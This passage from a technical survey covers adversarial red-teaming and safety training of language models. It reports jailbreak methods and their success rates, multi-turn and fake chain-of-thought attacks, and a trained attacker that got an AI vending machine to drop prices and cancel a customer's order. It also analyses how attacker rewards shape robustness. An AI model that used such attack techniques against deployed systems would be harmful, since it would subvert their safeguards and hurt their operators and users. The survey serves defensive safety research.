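Fixed prompts don't adapt to the defender, so several studies also used automated attack methods. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the defender's replies, and TAP explores a tree of rewrites. GCG, a gradient-based method, adds a suffix that needn't be readable. Paulus and colleagues ran all three against Qwen defenders after training, and also gave their own trained attacker ten attempts at each request.

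| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly less often against AdvGame's defender than the attacker it was trained against did, so its resistance to readable attacks extended to methods not used in its training. GCG succeeded more than twice as often as the training attacker. This supports the earlier concern about rare prompts, although Paulus and colleagues deliberately did not design the method to stop unreadable attacks such as GCG's.

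The last column also includes cross-play, in which AdvGame's attacker succeeded 40.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam's defender, compared with 11.3% against the defender it trained with. The main reason is probably that Self-RedTeam's defender was weaker against readable attacks in general, since PAIR and TAP produced similar gaps.

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's Qwen defender against five attack methods. Training reduced GCG's success rate from 43.9% to 11.3% and TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%. AutoDAN-Turbo, the most successful of the five, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

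If training had reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium of MAGIC's game, then by the theorem every response to every prompt would be safe, and each of these success rates would be zero. Differences between judges might explain a small nonzero rate, but hardly one of 54.7%. The theorem can still be correct, because training did not produce the defender it describes.

The same applies to Self-RedTeam. Its reward for appropriate refusals should rule out unsafe responses at equilibrium, at least on prompts a permitted attacker could send. But after training, PAIR attacks still succeeded on 10.8% to 18.5% of requests, depending on the model.

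Both theorems cover only single-turn games, but attacks that take several turns matter in practice. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time against Liu and colleagues' Qwen defenders. Against MAGIC's defender, at least one of ten attack strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful requests, although only 43.0% of individual attack prompts succeeded. Reporting only the second figure would understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

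*Reflections and Fragments*, published in October 2026, describes training an attacker and a defender on multi-turn mosaic attacks, each as a separate adapter on the same frozen model. The main experiments test each trained role against an untrained opponent. The table gives attack success rates on requests held out from the training dataset.

| Model | Both roles untrained | Trained attacker, untrained defender | Untrained attacker, trained defender |
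|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

The attacker and defender both improved on all three models. But an untrained attacker is an easy test for a trained defender, and Gemma still failed in almost half of the conversations. The refusal rate for harmless requests on WildJailbreak also rose, from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma, so some of the extra safety came from greater caution.

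### Cross-play between shared and separate models

La Malfa and colleagues ran a cross-play test between Self-RedTeam and their own method, which gives each role a separate adapter. They set each attacker against the other method's defender, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They also tested both attackers on the untrained model.

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success against the other method's defender |
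|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Shared model, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapter, 7B | 24% | 18% |
| Shared model, 7B | 9% | 6% |

If both methods had reached equilibria of the same zero-sum game, the two cross-play rates for each size should be equal. The gaps of 11 and 12 percentage points are about two and a half standard errors, so the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain them. So at least one pair seems to have been out of equilibrium, assuming GPT-5.4's verdicts track the training reward closely enough.

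La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-model defender is "markedly more permissive". The first column of results weakens that conclusion, because the separate attackers succeeded about two to three times as often against the same untrained model, so their advantage in cross-play could come mostly from better attacks. Compared with the untrained model, the shared 3B defender reduced its opponent's success by about half and the separate 3B defender by two thirds. At 7B, the reductions were a quarter and a third. These differences favour separate adapters only slightly, and with 100 requests they could be due to chance.

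The comparison also varies both whether the attacker and defender share weights and whether training uses adapters. Self-RedTeam updates all the weights of one model, while the alternative freezes the model and trains small adapters. Training a single shared adapter for both roles would separate the two effects.

On fixed prompts, separate adapters lost their advantage over Self-RedTeam as the models grew. At 3B, separate adapters did better on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. At 7B, each method led on three and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam led on five of the seven. On HarmBench, for example, its failure rate was 5.6%, compared with 9.3% for separate adapters.

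The attacks also became more alike in length. At 3B, the separate attacker's prompts averaged 233 tokens and the shared model's averaged 59. At 14B, the averages were 136 and 122. Sharing weights may therefore matter less in larger models, although one training run of each kind isn't enough to establish a trend.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it couldn't try attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red is therefore a much stronger attacker than those in most of the academic studies.

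The 0.05% figure mentioned earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same summary, covers only direct prompt injections from GPT-Red, which also supplied attacks for the model's training.

Wallace and colleagues also report tests that are further from the training data. They ranked GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding for testing. GPT-5.6's rate of resisting attacks rose to between just over 50% and 89% on these tests, so almost half of the attacks still worked on the hardest one. The failure rates are pessimistic because the tests select for strong attacks, and some failures reflect labelling errors, but the rates are still far above 0.05%.

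In another test, GPT-Red attacked successive GPT models in scenarios from the 2025 challenge. Its success rate fell steadily with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the challenge, none worked on GPT-5.6, but people had written those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it.

### Has anyone measured exploitability?

None of these studies reports a new attacker trained against the finished defender among its main results. Some compare attackers and defenders from different points in the same training run, which gives partial evidence.

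Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from several stages of training against each other, using 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and later attackers made little progress. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. But the same pattern would appear if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success suggests that better attacks were available.

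Wallace and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in a smaller self-play experiment. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This is evidence against cycles in which an attacker forgets old tricks as it learns new ones, but it doesn't show that the last attacker was close to a best response.

The automated attack methods give lower bounds on exploitability. With ten attempts per request, GCG's success rate against AdvGame's defender was 14 percentage points higher than the training attacker's, so the attacker's exploitability on those requests was at least 14 points. The true figure could be much higher, because GCG searches for only one kind of attack and doesn't learn from one request to the next.

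Experiments on models without adversarial training suggest how much training could strengthen an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7B attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, allowing one message per attack. Its success rate on held-out requests rose from 15.8% to 72.5%. When Tava trained an attacker against a small frozen model, the share of requests for which at least one of eight attacks worked rose from 23% to 100%. A developer who tests a defender only with an untrained attacker could therefore miss most of the defender's weaknesses.

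Applying the same procedure to a finished defender would be harder, because successful attacks would be rare at first. If an attacker is rewarded only for success and compares its attacks in groups of 16, a success rate of one in 1,000 means that only about 1.6% of groups contain a success to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they started both models from scratch, because deflecting weak attacks was easier for the defender than discovering new ones was for the attacker. They solved it by training the attacker first.

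A new attacker's failure could therefore mean either that the defender is safe or that the attacker never learned. To tell which, a tester could give the same attacker the same amount of training against an earlier version of the model with known weaknesses. If it found those weaknesses, its failure against the finished defender would be much stronger evidence of safety. Because attackers tend to settle on one kind of attack, the tester would also need to do several runs from different starting points and report the most successful one, not the average.

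## What the concepts imply for designing the attacker

A developer can't simply choose which equilibrium training reaches, but can choose the attacker's rewards, which attacks it may send and how often it tries each kind. These choices create or remove many of the unsafe equilibria described so far. In the two-prompt game, for example, removing the penalty on B would force the defender to refuse B.

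### Rewards that stand in for success

An attacker's reward often only approximates what the developer wants it to find. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in image classifiers, where the attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. An attack either succeeds or fails, so success alone provides no useful gradient for training. Developers usually substitute a smoother measure, cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The attacker tries to raise this loss and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

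The replacement works for the defender but not for the attacker. With suitable scaling, the loss is never lower than the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Lowering the loss far enough therefore forces the error to 0, but raising the loss doesn't force the error up to 1. If η* is the change to image x that maximises the loss ℓ, then

error(x + η*) ≤ ℓ(x + η*),

and the right-hand side can be very large while the left-hand side is 0.

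An attacker that maximises the classifier's loss can choose an attack that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose there are ten labels. One attack leads the classifier to give a probability of 11% to the correct label, 9% to one wrong label and 10% to each of the others. The classifier still picks the correct label, so the attack fails, but the loss is −log 0.11, or 2.21. Another attack leads it to give 49% to the correct label and 51% to a wrong one. This attack succeeds, but the loss is only 0.71.

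Robey and colleagues also construct a complete classifier with this flaw. It has three labels, and its scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The correct label for the input (0, −1) is the first, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.8. Within that range, the loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97 and the classifier still predicts the correct label. At about (0.57, −0.43), the loss is 0.92, but the classifier predicts the wrong label.

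Their remedy gives the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. An attack succeeds when the margin is positive, so an attacker that truly maximises it finds a successful attack whenever one exists. If the largest possible margin is negative, no permitted change to the image can succeed. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, now on the images this attacker produces.

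Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the usual method voids all guarantees of robustness. The loss is at least as high as the error for every possible change, so its true maximum also limits the worst error. A classifier gives a wrong label only if it assigns the correct one a probability of 1/2 or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. If the maximum loss were below 0.69, no attack could succeed. But the developer can't infer safety from a failed attack, because a loss-maximising attack can fail where another would succeed.

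In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the margin-based attacker mainly prevented a decline late in training. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.9% at the best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last with the usual method, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% with the margin-based attacker. When the margin attack was used to test nine leading classifiers, its estimates of accuracy under attack were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster. In training, however, it takes more compute than the usual method because it prepares a separate attack for each wrong label.

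A language model attacker can face the same problem if its reward is a judge's harm score. Suppose one prompt always gets a borderline reply that scores 4 out of 10, while another gets a dangerous answer that scores 10 in 30% of attempts and a refusal that scores 0 in the rest. The first prompt averages 4 and the second averages 3, so the attacker sends the first. If the reward were 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for anything else, it would send the second.

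### Gibberish and swapped goals

A zero-sum attacker's reward rises as the defender's falls, and the defender's reward may penalize harmless failures as heavily as dangerous ones. In AdvGame, the defender should deflect harmful requests by offering safe, related information. The judge's instructions assign the lowest scores, 0 to 2 out of 10, to both unreadable text and direct answers to harmful requests. A zero-sum attacker would therefore gain as much from eliciting gibberish as from eliciting instructions for a crime. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training wouldn't come close to the equilibrium and the defender wouldn't become robust.

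They instead reward the attacker more if the defender complies when the seed request is harmful, or deflects when it is harmless. The table uses illustrative scores to show the effect for a harmful request.

| Response | Defender's reward | Zero-sum attacker's reward | Reward with swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |

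With swapped goals, the attacker could cheat by rewriting a harmful seed request as a harmless one, which the defender would answer. A second judge therefore rejects prompts that change the seed's meaning, and a rejected prompt always ranks below one that keeps it.

Paulus and colleagues didn't test the swap on its own. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses a similar training algorithm but swaps the goals and gives each role its own model. With Qwen, this version failed less often than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak (22.3% vs. 41.1%) and DAN (31.7% vs. 36.3%). But GCG succeeded more often against it (32.9% vs. 23.4%), and it answered fewer harmless prompts (93.6% vs. 98.4%). Any of these differences could come from the separate models rather than the swap.

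They did test other parts of the design separately, with these failure rates for the Qwen defender:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the correct format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

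The choice of judge mattered more than whether the attacker learned. With separate scores, training rewards looked better while the defender became less safe. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were exploiting errors in the scores.

### Discounts instead of penalties

Swapping the goals makes the game general-sum, but it need not weaken the guarantee against dangerous answers. Suppose the attacker earns a positive reward w(x) when prompt x gets an unsafe answer, and 0 when an attack fails. Suppose also that the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately, and that its best responses are all safe. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives only safe responses to the prompts it receives, so the attacker earns 0. If the defender ever answered some other prompt unsafely, the attacker could earn more than 0 by sending that prompt, so the strategies would not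 be an equilibrium. The defender therefore always responds safely to any prompt the attacker can send.

The weights w(x) can differ as much as the developer likes. In the two-prompt game, a developer could give the attacker a reward of 1 for a successful attack with A and 0.1 for one with B, instead of subtracting 2 whenever it sends B. The attacker would still concentrate on A at first, but once the defender refused A, the attacker could get more reward by sending B, and the defender would have to refuse that too.

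A discount works only if it leaves the reward for failure unchanged. Suppose a successful attack earns 1 and a failed one −1, and the developer multiplies both by 0.1 for B. If the defender always refuses B, the attacker gets −0.1 for sending B and an average of 2a − 1 for sending A, where a is the rate of unsafe answers to A. The attacker has no reason to switch to A unless a exceeds 0.45, so an equilibrium can have the defender answering A unsafely 45% of the time.

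The argument also fails in the mild-severe game, where the defender can't choose its responses separately, and for ambiguous prompts, where the defender's best response may be to help some harmful users. It covers only failures that the attacker is rewarded for finding. An attacker with swapped goals gets no reward for finding prompts that produce gibberish, so the defender may keep producing it.

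Banning some attacks outright during training still leaves gaps in the defense, as GCG's success against AdvGame's defender showed. Paulus and colleagues suggest that developers can block unreadable prompts with a filter that measures how improbable a text is. The filter also blocks these prompts when outsiders send them, so in effect the attacks in public use match those in training again. A restriction on the training attacker is much easier to justify when a filter enforces the same restriction on everyone else.

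### Regret as the attacker's payoff

Zero-sum attackers can also waste training on impossible situations, as Huang and colleagues pointed out. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that builds mazes for a learning agent. The adversary is rewarded for regret, defined here as the best reward any agent could get in the maze minus the reward this agent gets, so it gains nothing by walling off the goal.

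The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the PAIRED method estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes. The adversary and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's reward minus the first agent's. To reduce noise, PAIRED subtracts the first agent's average reward from the reward for the antagonist's best attempt.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and successes are clearly better than failures, then minimising worst-case regret produces such a policy. Suppose failures earn between 0 and 1 and successes between 5 and 7. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 2 in any maze. A policy that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 5 − 1 = 4 there, so it can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

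In safety training, the regret on prompt x is m(x) − S(x), where m(x) is the highest score any response can earn and S(x) is the defender's average score. If the attacker earns this regret and the defender earns its negative, the game is zero-sum. The defender's best responses are the same as when it earns S(x), because m(x) doesn't depend on the defender's behavior. If one defender can earn the highest possible score on every prompt, the value of the game is 0, and every equilibrium defender has zero regret on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

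Rewarding the attacker for the defender's regret makes a Nash equilibrium as strong as a subgame-perfect one. In the original zero-sum game, a defender could answer the question about cleaning products dangerously half the time, because its average score of 0 there was no worse than its score on harmful requests. The defender's regret on that question is 1, so an attacker rewarded for regret would send it. A defender that refuses everything has the same regret there, so rewarding regret also rules out useless defenders.

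Estimating m(x) is difficult. A developer could sample responses from several models and take the highest score, but if none of the samples is good, the estimate will be too low to reveal the weakness. If the best sampled answer to the cleaning question scored only 0.2, the regret would appear to be 0.2 instead of 1.

### When some regret is unavoidable

If the defender can't respond optimally in every situation, a regret-maximising attacker may concentrate on cases where the defender can't improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal in different arms, so the agent can only guess. It earns 1 for choosing the arm with the goal and −1 for choosing the other, and its regret is 1. In ordinary mazes regret is at most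 0.9, so the adversary sends only T-mazes. The agent can then reach the lowest possible worst-case regret without learning to solve ordinary mazes.

Ambiguous prompts have the same effect in safety training. Suppose a carer and a poisoner send the same question, and the defender earns 1 for answering the carer, −9 for answering the poisoner and 0 for refusing. If it answers with probability 0.1, its regret is 0.9 with either sender, and no other probability gives a lower maximum regret. Suppose the attacker can also send a plainly harmful request, where an unsafe answer earns the defender −0.5 and a refusal earns 0. Regret on this request can't exceed 0.5, so the attacker never sends it, and the defender may answer it unsafely every time.

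Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, in which a "level" is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary used.
3. Remove those levels and solve the regret game on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
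4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level.

Each round leaves the agent's regret on earlier levels unchanged. It also cannot raise the worst regret on the remaining levels, because the agent could always keep its previous policy. In the safety example, the first round settles the defender's response to the ambiguous question. In the second round, a new attacker can send only the plainly harmful request, and the defender learns to refuse it.

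One of their experiments uses 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Pulling it earns 1, and pulling any other earns −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes all rewards and penalties ten times as large. Guessing then earns −9.7 on average, while the correct lever would earn 10, so the regret is 19.7. When the answer is visible, ignoring it gives a regret of at most 2. Ordinary regret-based training therefore spent almost all its time on hidden answers, and the agent performed badly even when it could see the correct lever. The agent trained with the refined method guessed equally well when the answer was hidden, and it always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

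Beukman and colleagues designed their tasks to have this problem, and they note that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels. With language models, a developer also can't hold the model's behaviour constant on some prompts while training the same weights on others, so the developer would have to keep the earlier prompts in training and check for relapses.

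### Goals that only rare situations reveal

Regret can also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developer did not intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

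Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can miss this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and only one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the maximum average reward may produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes it meets after training have the cheese outside the corner, and it loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss will be above 0.72.

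Their second theorem shows that minimising worst-case regret prevents the problem. If the agent can see which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret everywhere. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore loses at most ε on average, whatever mix of mazes it meets later. The theorem requires that the reward be correct in the rare mazes and that the adversary be able to produce them.

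Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both ideas in three simple grid worlds. With random sampling, agents in two of the worlds learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Regret-based training did better in most cases. The strongest version, which knew the true best reward and could make edited copies of difficult levels, learned the intended goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

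Poor estimates of regret could make the method worse than random sampling. In one grid world, the agent collected keys to open chests, and chests were scarce in the levels that revealed the wrong goal. The agent seldom did well in those levels by luck, so estimating regret from its best past result gave too low a value, and the adversary neglected them. When no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary helped only if it could edit a level into one that did. An adversary that minimised the agent's reward produced agents that performed badly everywhere.

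### Diverse attackers and populations

An attacker has to produce attacks that are both varied and effective. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers often repeat known strategies or find new ones that don't work. One remedy it describes is to have a capable model brainstorm many different goals for the attacker, such as getting advice on stealing a car. A developer who sets goals this way controls how often each appears, whereas a novelty bonus works only if the attacker responds to it. If the developer uses a bonus, giving it only for successful attacks, as Yu and colleagues do, is safer because it raises w(x) without rewarding failure.

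Training several attackers can also increase variety. Ma and colleagues, cited by Paulus and colleagues, evolve diverse red-team models over many rounds. The double-oracle method is a standard way to build such a population. It starts with a few attackers and defenders, finds an equilibrium among them, trains a best response to each side's equilibrium mixture, and adds the new models to the population. In a finite zero-sum game, repeating these steps eventually reaches an equilibrium of the whole game.

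In a general-sum game, the method may stop at an unsafe equilibrium. If the population in the mild-severe game starts with one attacker that sends mild prompts and one fragile defender, each is the best response to the other, so the method adds no new attackers or defenders. The population then never includes a severe attack. To avoid this, the developer has to include severe attackers from the start and give them a fixed share of training. In the mild-severe game, any share above a quarter makes the defender robust.

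OpenAI reports that as GPT-Red's varied defenders became more robust, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more diverse attacks. An early version discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which insert text that looks like the defender's own reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop suggests that training on a newly discovered family of attacks can work well, although the two models differ in many other ways.

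### Design rules

The equilibrium concepts suggest several practical rules, but experiments support only some of them.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount unwanted attacks instead of penalising them | The attacker avoids prompts that outsiders can use | More training on unnatural prompts | Theory only |
| Reward the attacker for regret | Training on hopeless cases; defenders that refuse everything | Estimating the best possible response | Theory and experiments, but not on language models |
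| Give every attack family a minimum share | The defender never trains on some attacks | Training on attacks that already fail | Theory and experiments in grid worlds |
| Break ties against the defender | The developer selects a defender with a hidden weakness | More refusals or more testing | Theory only |
| Commit to a testing rate | Violations return when testing stops | Most tests find nothing | Theory only |
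| Give the attacker separate parameters | The two roles interfere, or outsiders gain an attack tool | A second model or adapter | Mixed experiments |
| Train a new attacker for the final test | The defender resists only familiar attackers | Several extra training runs | Experiments show that training strengthens attackers |

The training program can directly enforce a minimum share of attacks for each family, so these minimums don't depend on the attacker's reward. Suppose each failure loses the defender 1, and its average loss over all training attacks is 0.001. If a family makes up 1% of the attacks, the defender can fail on at most 10% of that family's attacks. If the family makes up 0.1%, the defender could fail on all of them. Minimums of 1% for twenty families would take up a fifth of training. The grid-world thresholds of 1% and 10% suggest that no single minimum suits every task.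 Minimums also don't ensure that training covers every prompt in a family, or any family that the developer hasn't thought of.

When two defenders have the same average failure rate, the developer should prefer the one that fails less on its weakest family of attacks, because an outsider can choose that family. Suppose attacks are divided equally among ten families, and two defenders each fail on 2% of attacks overall. If one fails on 2% of every family and the other fails on 20% of one family and none of the rest, the developer should prefer the first. This rule is for selecting and testing defenders. During training, Paulus and colleagues judge each attack by the better of two responses from the defender, which favours the defender, and they report that this produced a slightly better defender.

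**Testing rates.** The developer should set a fixed testing rate in the training program, as in the testing game, and include old attacks to catch relapses. If the defender relapses and fails on 10% of the attacks in a family, 20 tests from that family have an 88% chance of revealing it. If it fails on only 1%, the same chance requires about 210 tests.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use its skill at attacking. The evidence that separation also improves the defender is weaker, because separate adapters lost their advantage in the larger models that La Malfa and colleagues tested. A developer who uses the same weights for attacker and defender should at least test whether outsiders can get the released model to write attacks.

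The final test should use a new attacker that earns a reward only for success, without the training penalties. This attacker may not need much access to the finished system. For example, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. If the developer trains the defender on the test attacker's successful attacks, that attacker becomes part of training, and the next test needs another new one.
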